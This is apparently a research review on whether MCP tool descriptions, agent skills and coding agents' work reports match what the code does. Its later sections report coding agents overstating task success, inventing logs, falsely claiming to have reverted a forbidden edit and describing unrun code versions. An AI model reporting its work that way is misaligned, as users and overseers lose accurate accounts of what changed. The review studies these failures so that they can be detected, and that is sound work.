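Undeclared side effects make up 24.8% of the mismatches that Shi and colleagues found, or roughly 470 tools (2.8% of those they checked). An agent connected to five average servers sees about 40 tools, so on average about one of them would have an undeclared side effect. Mismatches are concentrated in certain servers, so many agents would have no such tool and some would have several.

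The true share is probably higher than 2.8%, because Shi and colleagues counted each mismatched tool under only one primary subtype. The order tool and the "local" PDF converter from the previous section both combine a false claim with an undeclared side effect. If the false claim was the primary subtype, the 24.8% doesn't include the side effect. It also leaves out the 2,170 tools without descriptions, even though any side effects they have are undisclosed unless the tool's name reveals them.

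The 2.8% is also a share of all tools with descriptions, including tools that only read data and have nothing to disclose. Shi and colleagues don't report how many tools have side effects, so we can't calculate how often descriptions of those tools disclose them. If a quarter of the tools had side effects worth mentioning, the same 470 cases would mean that about one in nine of those tools had descriptions that omitted them. That rate would be more relevant than the 2.8% to an agent about to call a tool that changes something.

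A separate survey of 10,831 MCP servers, *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found 773 cases of undocumented side effects and 931 of undeclared behaviour. If each case is one server, 7.1% of the servers have undocumented side effects. This percentage is uncertain because the paper sometimes calls the cases servers and sometimes tools.

Studies of skills disagree about how common omissions are. More than half of the deviations in Wu and colleagues' study are undeclared capabilities, most often reading or writing files, running programs and handling credentials. Only 41 of the 442 inconsistencies that Meng and colleagues labelled are undeclared behaviours, and the gap remains large without the 89 inconsistencies that come from a set of skills for testing attacks. A likely reason for the difference is that much of what Wu and colleagues count as undeclared appears openly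 in the skill's instructions, which an agent reads only after choosing the skill.

Skill authors can also fill in an optional field listing tools that the agent may use without asking the user. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, checked this field in 6,061 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, and found that only 770 (12.7%) listed anything. Of those 770, 59% left out capabilities that the skill's files contain. The field grants permission in advance and was never intended as a full inventory, so these omissions don't break the format's rules, but reviewers can't treat the list as a disclosure of what the skill does. Authors on ClawHub filled in the field about twice as often as those on skillsmp, but 88% of the ClawHub lists were incomplete, compared with 31% on skillsmp. Encouraging authors to declare more may therefore do little for accuracy unless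 someone checks the declarations.

### Overclaims and other false statements

Shi and colleagues found that overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of mismatches (about 675 tools, or 4.0% of those they checked). They suggest that many descriptions include features that developers planned but never built. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in skills, where 218 of the 442 inconsistencies were claims with no implementation and another 183 were claims that conflicted with the code. But Wang and colleagues counted fewer claims of non-existent behaviour (572) than undeclared behaviours, so which type is most common may depend on the detector and its categories.

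Some overclaims are only inconvenient, but others make a dangerous tool look safe. The order tool, for example, is described as showing a confirmation prompt that it never shows. Similarly, if a user wants a contract to stay on their own computer, an agent has good reason to choose the PDF converter because it is described as local, but the converter would upload the contract.

Other mismatches look more like carelessness. Shi and colleagues found a tool described as "Save the generated server code to a file" that also changes the file's permissions so that every user of the computer can read and run it. The developer probably did this because someone has to run the generated server. Another tool, described as "Echo a message as a tool", returns the message together with a secret key from the server's environment. The key then enters the calling agent's context and could end up in a log or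 a later tool call. Li and colleagues examined some servers by hand and found that the documentation for one, zerops-mcp, describes read-only access to GitHub, but its code contains a function that changes user information.

The most frequent accuracy problem in Wang and colleagues' survey was giving the wrong meaning for a parameter, one of the values that an agent fills in when it calls a tool. They recorded 3,449 cases. Such an error can mislead an agent even if it has chosen the right tool. Shi and colleagues have no separate subtype for it, so their results don't show how common it is.

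Wang and colleagues also tested how descriptions affect an agent's choice between tools with identical code. When equivalent servers competed, a model chose the one whose description met the researchers' quality standard 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. In another test, descriptions written for accuracy were chosen 8.8 percentage points more often than ones that did poorly on accuracy. The model couldn't see the code, so it was presumably responding to detail and precision rather than to truth. A developer who describes planned features just as precisely might gain as many calls, although the experiment didn't test false descriptions of this kind. It also used only GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model.

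### Oversight or intent

Wu and colleagues classified 163,754 of the 250,706 deviations, attributing 81.1% of these to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. Fifteen rules, applied in a fixed order, labelled 45.9% of the grouped deviations. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the others after reading each skill's full list of deviations, so that it could spot multi-step attacks.

Several of the rules almost determine the label in advance. One labels a deviation as credential theft if it involves both a credential and an outgoing network request. The analysis doesn't record where data goes, so a weather skill that sends its API key (a password for a web service) to the weather service could count as theft if its metadata doesn't mention the key. Another rule treats every capability in the instruction-level category, such as telling the agent to hide its actions, as an attempt to hijack the agent. This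 largely explains why 96% of the undeclared capabilities in that category have a hostile label.

Other choices push the result towards oversight. The rules generally put unused declarations under oversight, and these make up about 40% of the grouped deviations. Most of the hostile labels are on undeclared capabilities. If all of them were, about 31% of undeclared capabilities would be labelled hostile. Wu and colleagues also included 8,004 ambiguous cases in the 81.1%, but removing them changes the split only slightly, to 80.1% oversight and 19.9% hostile.

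The human check of 150 deviations covered only the capabilities, so nobody has validated the intent labels. The split is a rough way to decide which skills to review first, but it doesn't measure what developers intended. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed 157 deliberately malicious skills among 98,380 from two other registries. That is about 0.16%, far below the 8.8% that Wu and colleagues' classifier labelled malicious.

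Mismatches also cluster on certain servers, which is easier to explain by habit than by malice. Shi and colleagues found that 183 servers, 8.3% of their sample, contained 60.3% of all mismatched tools. If every described tool had the same independent 11.2% chance of a mismatch, and every server had the average number of tools, about 63% of the servers with descriptions would have at least one mismatch, but only 38% do. Differences in the number of tools per server account for part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

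Mismatches in the same server also tend to be alike. In servers with more than one mismatched tool, 66% of those tools had the server's most common subtype. This figure is somewhat inflated, because in a server with two mismatched tools at least one always has the most common subtype. Still, Shi and colleagues plausibly attribute the repeated mistakes to the template and documentation style that tools in a server often share. Wu and colleagues likewise suspect that many unused declarations come from copied templates. A reviewer who finds one wrong description has good reason to check every other tool from the same server.

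Popularity is a poor guide to accuracy. In Li and colleagues' results, the most severe mismatches affect 3.5% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) and none of the 19 servers with at least 10,000. But the combined share of servers below 80% rises from 13.6% in the least popular group to 24.4% among the 86 servers with 1,000 to 9,999 stars, and to five of the 19 most popular. The two most popular groups are small, and popular servers may have more features than a README can cover. The share below 80% also varies by marketplace, from 22.3% at mcpmarket to 13.6% at Smithery and 11.3% at mcp_world.

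### The missing comparison between human and AI authors

All of these samples mix tools written by people with tools written by AI agents, and no study appears to compare how often the two groups' descriptions are wrong. The rates also may not apply to the newest tools. Shi and colleagues took their servers from a dataset that other researchers published in 2025, when AI assistance was less common among new servers than by early 2026.

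The closest study covers descriptions of code changes rather than tools. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by coding agents and found that 406 (1.7%) had descriptions that matched the code poorly. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 4.5% for Cursor, so a comparison that groups all AI authors together could hide large differences. The 1.7% figure covers only agents, so it can't show whether people do better. A pull request is also easier to describe than a tool, because the author has just made the change and doesn't have to predict what it will do in later use.

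Studies that compare human and AI authors measure qualities other than whether descriptions match the code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares defects in Python, Java and C code written by people and by several models. Zhang and colleagues compared skills with and without AI markers on safety and portability.

The design of *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) would suit the missing comparison. It tracked later changes to 508 AI-generated files and 508 human-written files from the same 100 code repositories and the same period. Choosing files from the same projects helps separate the effect of the author from differences in subject, standards and age.

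For MCP tools, most of the necessary data already exists. Stein recorded signs of AI help for 19,388 servers, and Shi and colleagues labelled mismatches in 2,214. A researcher could join the two as follows:

1. Match the servers by the address of their code repository, and use the version of the code in which the detector found the mismatches.
2. Use each project's history to find who last changed a tool's description and who last changed its code. Stein's label applies to a whole server, but a person may have written some of the descriptions in an AI-assisted project.
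3. Sort the tools by whether an agent signed the change to the description, the change to the code, both or neither. The dates would also show which descriptions are older than the code they describe.
4. Compare tools from the same project where possible, or otherwise from servers of similar age and size. The analysis should treat the server, not the tool, as the independent unit, because errors cluster within servers.

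The comparison should also report overclaims and omissions separately. Horikawa and colleagues found that Claude Code's typical commit message is 73 words, compared with 10 for people working in the same projects. If agents' tool descriptions are also longer, they may disclose more side effects but contain more statements that could be false, and a single mismatch rate would combine these opposite effects.

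The main weakness would be that unsigned AI work would count as human. The problem is especially large for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that Codex commits appear under the developer's own account and that fewer than 2% carry any marker. Codex was the main assistant on only 6.0% of the AI-assisted servers in Stein's data, probably an undercount for this reason.

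Missing markers would make the error rates of AI-written and human-written descriptions look closer than they are. Suppose AI agents wrote half of all descriptions, and 15% of these are wrong, compared with 8% of human descriptions. If markers identify only 40% of the AI-written descriptions, the unmarked group contains five human descriptions for every three AI-written ones, and its error rate is 10.6%. The measured gap would then be 4.4 percentage points instead of the true 7. If agents that leave markers also differ in accuracy from those that don't, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

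Older tools can't provide a reliable baseline of human-written descriptions, because MCP dates from late 2024, when developers already had AI assistants. The surest fix would be an experiment in which people and models describe the same code, so that researchers know who wrote each description.

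## How to test whether a model describes its own code accurately

The error rates for published tools don't measure how accurately a model describes code it has just written, because nobody knows who wrote most of those descriptions, what instructions the author had, or whether someone changed the code afterwards. A controlled test removes these doubts. Researchers already have several ways to score AI-written documentation, but in most of their experiments a model documents functions that other people wrote. Few of the scores would change if a description failed to mention that the code uploads data.

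### What the usual scores measure

The traditional method compares a model's description of code with one that a person wrote. BLEU counts shared short word sequences, ROUGE counts shared words, METEOR also accepts synonyms, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the texts' meaning. None of these metrics uses the code itself. "Searches the folder and lists old files" and "Searches the folder and deletes old files" would score as close matches on shared words because they differ by only one, even though the second tool destroys data.

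In *Context Matters*, Petrachini, França and Araújo (2026) computed these scores for documentation that three models wrote for 6,928 Python functions. Gemini 3 Flash's text became more similar to the human text when the model could see the documentation around each function. On a scale where 0.1 is a weak effect and 0.3 a medium one, the effect was 0.18–0.26 on similarity but only about 0.11 on rankings by an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Petrachini and colleagues think Gemini had most likely picked up the project's writing style.

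The human text is also a doubtful standard. The judge ranked it first less than 10% of the time against two versions by Gemini, compared with 42–53% against versions by GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek v3.2.

AI judges don't need a reference text, but their scores often mix accuracy with other qualities. In *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*, Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026) had four models rate documentation on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity, then multiplied the combined rating by a factor based on length. The factor is 1.2 for sections averaging 100–199 words and 0.7 for sections under 50. A perfectly accurate two-sentence tool description would lose 30% of its rating for being short.

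*DocAgent* (Yang, Simoulin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which several agents research, write and check the documentation for a code repository, and measures the documentation's truthfulness separately. To score a docstring, a model extracts the name of every project function, class or attribute that the docstring mentions, and a program looks these names up in a map of the repository. The existence ratio is the share of names that exist. DocAgent reached 95.74% with GPT-4o mini, while the same model reached 61.10% when it saw only the code to be documented. The paper's counts of extracted and verified names don't reproduce these percentages, so the percentages are best read as a rough ranking.

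A high existence ratio rules out little besides invented names. A docstring that says a function calls delete_user gets full credit if delete_user exists anywhere in the project, even if the function never calls it. The description of query_user_profile, the lookup tool that also updates last_access, mentions no other part of the code, so it contains no names to check. DocAgent's completeness score would also miss the omitted update, because it checks for standard sections such as parameters, return values and exceptions, and there is no section for side effects.

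In *Remember Your Trace*, Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure. They split documentation into short segments and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the source code supported each one. Across 20 Python repositories, the code supported 88.3% of what GPT-5-mini wrote when it documented each part separately, and 98.3% when it worked inside MemDocAgent, a system that stores earlier documents and checks new ones for contradictions. For the overviews that Claude Code produced with its /init command, the figure was 84.5%.

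This measure resembles disclosure precision but covers every statement, not only those about side effects. It isn't paired with a measure like disclosure coverage, so a model could reach 100% by including only statements that are easy to get right.

### Rebuilding the code from the documentation

A regeneration test reveals omissions in documentation. A researcher removes a function's code, gives a model only the documentation, and checks whether the model can write code that behaves the same way. If the documentation leaves out a step, the rebuilt function should lack it too. *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole projects by having a model answer questions and implement features with the documentation's help.

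Eghbali and colleagues use regeneration both to improve documentation and to score it. Their method, Documentary, handles one Python function at a time. For soft_br, the function documented only as "Soft breaks", it works like this:

1. A model receives the function's name and inputs, its current docstring and the rest of the source file, and writes the missing code. For soft_br, it wrote code that outputs a line break and adds a quotation marker if the text is a quotation.
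2. The same model compares its version with the original, lists the differences and decides whether the two are equivalent. Here it noticed that the original calls a function named pbr, sets a stored value named br_toggle, and never checks for quotations.
3. If the versions differ, the model finds the part of the docstring responsible for each difference, corrects it and adds what was missing. The docstring can't have more lines than the function. The new one for soft_br explains the paragraph break and the change to br_toggle.
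4. The model rebuilds the function from the new docstring, and the cycle continues for up to five rounds. One revision was enough for soft_br.
5. If every round fails, the model deletes any statement that matches nothing in the original code and makes a last attempt.

Eghbali and colleagues tried this on 238 functions from 12 projects and ran the projects' tests on the rebuilt code. The rebuilt code gave the same test results as the original for 81 functions (34.0%) when the model had written the docstrings in a single pass, and for 127 (53.4%) with Documentary's docstrings. Allowing docstrings two or three times as long as the function made the results worse, perhaps because the extra detail confused the model.

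Every role used gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. In the ratings by Ghrab and colleagues, it scored 3.15 out of 5 for documentation, compared with 4.68 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 34.0% therefore probably reflects the model's limits more than the task's difficulty, and current models should do considerably better.

Eghbali and colleagues give two figures for how often Documentary is right when it reports success. In their main results, 66.4% of the docstrings that Documentary declared equivalent passed the tests. In a later experiment, where other models rebuild functions from the same kind of docstring, they give the precision as 88.9% and don't explain the difference.

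Both figures appear to be the same ratio, so they must come from different runs or different selections of functions. In the later experiment, gpt-5-nano correctly rebuilt 89.6% of the functions and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 74.7%, which fits a starting point of 88.9% better than one of 66.4%. The 66.4% figure is safer to rely on because it belongs to the main experiment and is defined. It means a third of the model's own "equivalent" verdicts failed the tests.

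Eghbali and colleagues also tested whether a docstring lets a model predict what a function will do. They took 480 checks from 253 existing tests, hid the expected values, and asked gpt-4.1-nano to fill them in from the docstring, without seeing the function's code. They used only tests where the model got every value right when it could see the code, so most errors should come from omissions or mistakes in the docstring.

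| Docstring | Correct values | Tests with every value correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 280 of 480 (58.3%) | 105 of 253 (41.5%) |
| Single pass | 337 of 480 (70.2%) | 139 of 253 (54.9%) |
| Documentary | 356 of 480 (74.2%) | 153 of 253 (60.5%) |

The improvement of 12.8–24.5% in the paper's abstract doesn't match these results, in which Documentary scored 4.0 percentage points higher than single-pass docstrings and 15.9 points higher than the originals. Even with the best docstrings, the model got wrong about a quarter of the values that it could work out from the code.

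A correct prediction also doesn't guarantee a true docstring. One function in the paper reads which websites may send requests to a server, and uses an empty tuple (a Python list that can't be changed) if none are specified. Documentary's docstring includes this default, and the model using it correctly predicted the empty tuple. With the other two docstrings, the model wrongly predicted an ordinary empty list. But Documentary's docstring also contains the false statement that an empty tuple allows all websites, when it allows none. An agent relying on that statement would misjudge the server's security, yet the test counted the docstring as a success.

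### Why a rebuilt function can pass without its side effects

The regeneration experiments rely on unit tests, which are small automatic checks that mostly compare returned values with expected ones. Suppose a model rebuilds query_user_profile from its description, which doesn't mention the last_access update. The rebuilt tool would probably just read the profile. If the unit test checks only the returned name and address, both versions pass, and the incomplete description counts as equivalent to the code. The tests could miss an undisclosed upload in the same way, especially since developers often replace network services with stand-ins during tests.

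The model might notice the missing line in Documentary's comparison step, where it reads both versions. But the published success rates come from the unit tests, and the comparison can also miss differences because its prompt includes an instruction to ignore implicit errors and exceptions.

Even if some checks do cover a side effect, a model can fail them and still get a high average score. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests how well models predict a service's responses after a change to its code. In one scenario, a change to a program that limits how often users can make requests affects only 6 of the next 40 responses. Predictions that ignore the change score 85% overall and 0% on those six.

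A model may also rebuild a function without help from the documentation, by guessing what it does from its name and the surrounding code. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), docstrings led to a statistically significant improvement in the correctness of generated code for only two of seven models, and both gains were negligible in size. Eghbali and colleagues compare two kinds of generated docstring, but don't report how many of the 238 functions gpt-4.1-nano could have rebuilt without a docstring.

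Bae and colleagues include a condition without documentation, and every system they tested scored higher than this baseline. Using the documentation that Qwen3-Coder wrote in MemDocAgent, two other models rebuilt 46.1% of 564 functions on the first attempt.

Results on a larger scale are less encouraging. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next rebuild 29 Python libraries. The agent always received a statement of each library's purpose, the names that its tests required, and 30% of the tests. With only these, it passed 33.7% of the remaining tests. When it also received AI-written requirements and architecture documents, it passed 35.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

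The extra documents did make the rebuilt libraries more like the originals in structure, but the tests don't measure structure. The agent also ran out of steps in 69% of runs, which may have hidden some of the documents' benefit.

No published regeneration test appears to use the strongest models of late 2026. If those models scored higher, the cause could be better documentation, a better ability to guess what the documentation left out, or both.

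### What coding agents declare about their own projects

The closest thing to a direct test is to check a project's manifest, the file that lists the outside packages the code needs. A coding agent normally writes the manifest along with the code, so the file describes the agent's own work. Researchers can check its accuracy by running the program.

In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 tasks in each of four programming languages. They asked the agents to list every package, including those that other packages depend on. The researchers then ran each working program in a clean container and recorded which package files it opened. In the table, precision is the share of declared packages that the program loaded, and coverage is the share of loaded packages that the agent declared in its first manifest.

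| Language | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| Java | 94.0% | 65.3% |
| JavaScript | 41.3% | 25.8% |

The JavaScript averages combine very different results. Claude Code had a precision of 92.9%, Codex 21.4% and Gemini 4.0%. The table leaves out C++ because many of its libraries are built into the program before it runs and leave no trace.

In Python and Java, the agents rarely declared a package that the program didn't load, but they left out about three in ten of the packages it did load. Many of these omissions are harmless because package installers add indirect dependencies automatically. An earlier study by the same group, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), counted the missing packages that a person had to identify and add. By that measure, 13% of projects had an incomplete manifest.

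Tracing covers one run, so a package the program needs only for certain inputs can look unused. Repeating the test also matters because a model's declarations can vary between attempts. Claude Code attempted every task three times in separate sessions and never declared the same set of packages all three times, so a single attempt would be a poor basis for judging how well a model describes its code.

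A manifest is also easier to get right than a tool description. If the manifest omits a necessary package, the program usually crashes with an error message that shows what to add. The agent gets no such error when it leaves an upload out of a tool description.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, plan to measure disclosure in prose. Their study protocol, which they registered before collecting data, covers Claude Code and Codex. Each will work on five projects in five stages, in both Python and JavaScript, and every session will start in a fresh container. In one condition the agents receive no instruction about disclosure. In the other, a file in the project tells them to list all new libraries in their response to the user. The two scores are

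coverage = |disclosed ∩ used| / |used|

precision = |correctly disclosed| / |disclosed|

where the vertical bars give the number of libraries in a set. "Used" means the outside libraries that the code actually uses, and "disclosed" means those that the response names. A disclosure is correct if the library exists in the public package registry and appears in the code.

Lulla and colleagues predict that coverage and precision will both stay below 100% even with the instruction. They require coverage to be reliably below 100%, but a single session that names a wrong library would be enough to confirm their prediction about precision. Each condition has 100 sessions, one per combination, so a single mistake would mean little.

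No results had appeared by early December 2026. The protocol also covers only libraries and only what an agent tells its user, which is more like a report on a completed task than a description for later agents.

### A direct test of tool descriptions

The same approach can be extended from packages to side effects:

1. Give the author model a specification for a tool. Explain that another agent will see only the description, which should therefore mention every lasting change to data and every transfer of data to another party. The model writes the code and the description.
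2. Run the tool in a sandbox that records changes to files and databases, network requests and any programs it starts. Stand-ins for outside services let the requests succeed without sending real data.
3. Call the tool several times with varied inputs, including invalid ones, and list every effect.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the code or the log list the effects that the description mentions.
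5. Match the two lists and calculate disclosure coverage and disclosure precision.

*CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) demonstrates this recording on the functions of an existing benchmark. It compares the simulated environment before and after each call, using up to 40 starting states and stopping at 20 successful calls. It labels 79 functions as only reading data and 49 as writing it.

Logs can mislead, as two of the functions show. One changes the current folder, which alters only hidden state, and the original benchmark's checker never compares hidden state. The other always returns an error, so its label as a read is based on 82 failed calls. A reviewer should therefore also read the code for effects that occur only under special conditions, such as on a certain date.

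The reviewers need to agree on their categories before they see any descriptions. For *CAREFUL-Bench*, two people and two models judged which writes were destructive. The people counted removing an empty folder as deletion but not overwriting a file's content, and the models did the opposite.

A model with low coverage may not understand the code, may describe what it planned instead of what it built, or may know about an effect and not mention it. Coverage alone wouldn't separate these explanations, but three controls help.

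One test is to have two models each write a set of tools and then document both sets. If one model describes both sets less accurately, it is the weaker documenter. If each model describes its own tools less accurately than the other model does, having written the tools contributes to the errors.

**The model's own code without the earlier conversation.** In a new session, the model receives only its finished code and describes it again. If the new description is more accurate, something in the original conversation made the first one less accurate, perhaps an early plan that the final code no longer follows. If the new description is less accurate, the conversation contained information that the code doesn't show, such as what an outside service does with the data.

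A researcher can question the model directly in a separate copy of the original session. The researcher first asks it to list everything the tool changes or sends, then asks about specific effects, half of which the tool doesn't have. If the tool had all of them, a model that answered yes to every question would appear to know them all.

Suppose the original description leaves out an upload. The combined results of the new session and the direct questions would then point to different causes:

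| Description in the new session | Answer to the direct questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the upload | Denies it | The model doesn't recognise the upload in the code |
| Mentions the upload | Denies it | The earlier conversation misleads the model |
| Omits the upload | Names it | The model can find the upload but doesn't look for it or doesn't think it worth mentioning |
| Mentions the upload | Names it | Something about the original session led the model to leave the upload out |

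Leaving an effect of the code out of the documentation is most suspicious if the model can name that effect when asked, although the question may have made it look at the code again. Repeating the test with instructions that give the model a reason not to disclose the effect would give stronger evidence.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model writes a tool named archive_invoice, and the sandbox records five effects. The description mentions four effects, one of which doesn't exist.

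| Effect | Does it happen? | Is it in the description? |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a PDF copy in the archive folder | Yes | Yes |
| Marks the invoice as archived in the database | Yes | Yes |
| Emails a copy to the customer | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes the original file | Yes | No |
| Sends the amount to an analytics company | Yes | No |
| Records the change in an audit log | No | Yes |

The description mentions three of the tool's five actual effects, so its coverage is 3/5, or 60%. It also mentions one effect the tool doesn't have, so its precision is 3/4, or 75%.

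These scores give every effect equal weight. The description would also score 60% and 75% if it had mentioned the deletion and the analytics company but left out the PDF copy and the database change, though those omissions would be much less serious. A separate coverage score for deletions and transfers to other parties would show the difference. Here the description mentions only one of these three effects, the email to the customer. The false claim about an audit log also matters, because an agent might archive invoices more freely if it believed every change was recorded.

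If the model added the two missing effects and five invented ones to the description, coverage would rise to 100%, but precision would fall to 5/11, or 45%.

The weight given to false statements and omissions should depend on what the reader can see. *Reversa* (2026) cites experiments by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation harmed models' understanding of code, while missing documentation didn't necessarily do so. A model that can read the code can use it to fill the gaps, but a calling agent usually has no way to fill them, so omissions from a tool description should count at least as heavily as false statements.

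Coverage is undefined if a tool has no side effects, and precision is undefined if its description mentions none. Vangala and Malik set precision to 100% when an agent declared no packages but the program used some. In a test of tool descriptions, the same rule would reward descriptions that omit every side effect. It is fairer to leave undefined scores out of the average and report how many there were.

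The test also needs enough tools to measure coverage precisely. With 100 tools that have three effects each, a measured coverage of 60% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and more if omissions cluster in certain tools. A sample of that size can detect a large difference between two conditions but not a small one.

### Which parts researchers have run

Vangala and Malik compared what agents declare about their own code with a record of what the code does, but only for packages in manifests. *CAREFUL-Bench* recorded the effects of tools, but not to score how the models that wrote the tools described them. Bae and colleagues checked individual statements against code that other people wrote. Lulla and colleagues defined coverage and precision for prose but have no results yet. Nobody appears to have published the full test for tool descriptions or any of the three controls.

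Choosing the tasks is harder than setting up the sandbox and the scoring, which are fairly routine. If the specification asks for an upload, the model can disclose it by repeating the specification, so the test measures very little. The tasks should be ones where a model is likely to add side effects without being asked. Shi and colleagues' collection would be a good source, because it includes roughly 470 published tools with undeclared side effects. A researcher could write a specification for each tool's declared function, have the model build the tool, and keep the tasks where the new code also does something the specification didn't mention.

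## What coding agents' reports on their own work reveal

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a work report describing what it did and achieved. Work reports are the best-studied case of models describing their own code, and they serve much the same purpose as tool descriptions. A developer may read the report instead of the code, and an agent that resumes the task in a later session may have little other information about the earlier work.

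### How often reports contain unsupported claims

The best evidence from everyday work comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report per session where they could. They kept 435 reports after removing those outside the study's scope. One author labeled the claims in each report by comparing them with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%).

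Yang and colleagues counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went further than the records could support, so some of the claims they counted may have been true. They didn't count claims that the records couldn't settle, and some of those may have been false.

Unfaithful claims are concentrated in a small share of the reports. Of the 162 reports with unfaithful claims, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. Yang and colleagues later tested a detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and its published scores imply that 484 of these claims (about 21%) were unfaithful. Reports with one or two unfaithful claims can account for at most 148 of them. At least 336 must therefore come from the 57 reports with three or more, which make up 13% of the sample.

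The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their logs and worked on public code, so the rate may be different inside companies.

### What the unfaithful claims are about

Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims by type of error, using a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the problem.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", although some controls on the page still lacked the requested dropdown |
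| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | A count of 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A claim that one audio component caused the silence, although no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A claim that a new version was running well, based on a health check of the old one |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims fit more than one category. They cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users soon find out when a feature doesn't work, but they may never notice a wrong explanation of an old bug. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of those counted here.

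In one of these cases, an agent had to bring an existing pull request up to date. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request hadn't changed. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

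The agent first tried pushing to the expected branch name, again in the wrong repository. It then found the mistake, pushed to the contributor's copy and checked that the pull request contained its work. The merge, the tests and the first push were real. The agent's claim that it was "done" was false because the task included pushing the code to the right place, which the tests didn't check.

Across the challenged cases, resolving the problem took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time.

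Public bug reports contain more serious examples. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures in GitHub issues about coding models and agents. They labeled 86 incidents as containing unsupported claims about an agent's actions, 53 as containing fabricated evidence such as fake logs, and 50 as containing false assurances, and an incident could have more than one label. In one incident, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 not to modify existing code. It changed a configuration file anyway, then claimed to have undone the change when it hadn't. People file these reports when something has gone wrong, so the counts don't measure how often such failures happen.

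### Detecting unfaithful claims

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which has GPT-6 Astra pick out the claims in a report, compare each one with the agent's log and return a verdict with evidence. The four categories guide what the detector looks for. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same report and log and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

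| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 of 484 (87.0%) | 289 of 484 (59.7%) |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score for faithful claims and one for unfaithful claims, then averages the two.

In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", although users had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this false claim, which the plain prompt missed. But FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, which the command normally does, because the agent never checked that the file existed.

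The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the categories and how much from checking claims one at a time. The same team wrote the categories, built the detector and labelled the reports, so labels from another team would be a harder test.

### Agents that build other agents

An agent that builds another agent is in much the same position as an author model, because what it builds will later run without it. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave five models 25 tasks that involved creating agents from scratch, adding features to existing ones or improving an agent's benchmark score. Each model could test its work on a limited set of cases, and the researchers then ran the finished agent on new ones.

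For the first and third kinds of task, Wang and colleagues compared 61 final reports with the builders' own logs, files and test feedback. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted failure or only partial completion. If both kinds of report were equally reliable, all nine contradictions would fall among the completion reports only about 2% of the time. Builders' reports therefore seem more trustworthy when they admit failure than when they claim success, although 21 reports are too few to rule out a 10% error rate among the admissions.

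Nine is also a low count, because a report didn't count as unsupported just because the agent later failed on the new cases. Most agents built from scratch did fail, scoring an average of 11.2 out of 100, so a customer who took "complete" to mean that the agent worked would often have been wrong.

Several of the false reports described code that the builder had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output for both test cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. In another task, the benchmark kept GPT-5.5's third version because it had scored best, but the model's final report described features found only in the fourth. Tool documentation can be wrong in the same way if a model writes it for a version other than the one delivered.

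Some of the agents that the builders delivered also made false claims when they ran. In 13 of the 33 feature-adding runs where builders successfully submitted a modified agent, that agent reported an outcome that its own effect logs or stored data contradicted. One agent reported that it had applied a set of changes exactly once, but the log showed that it had never applied them locally, and a file was still missing. A run counted toward the 13 if any of its six test cases had a false report, so the share of individual test cases with one could be much lower.

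These 13 results show that a tool with an accurate description can still return a false result, which may be the calling agent's only evidence of what happened. They don't show how honestly the builders described their work.

### Studies that found few false reports

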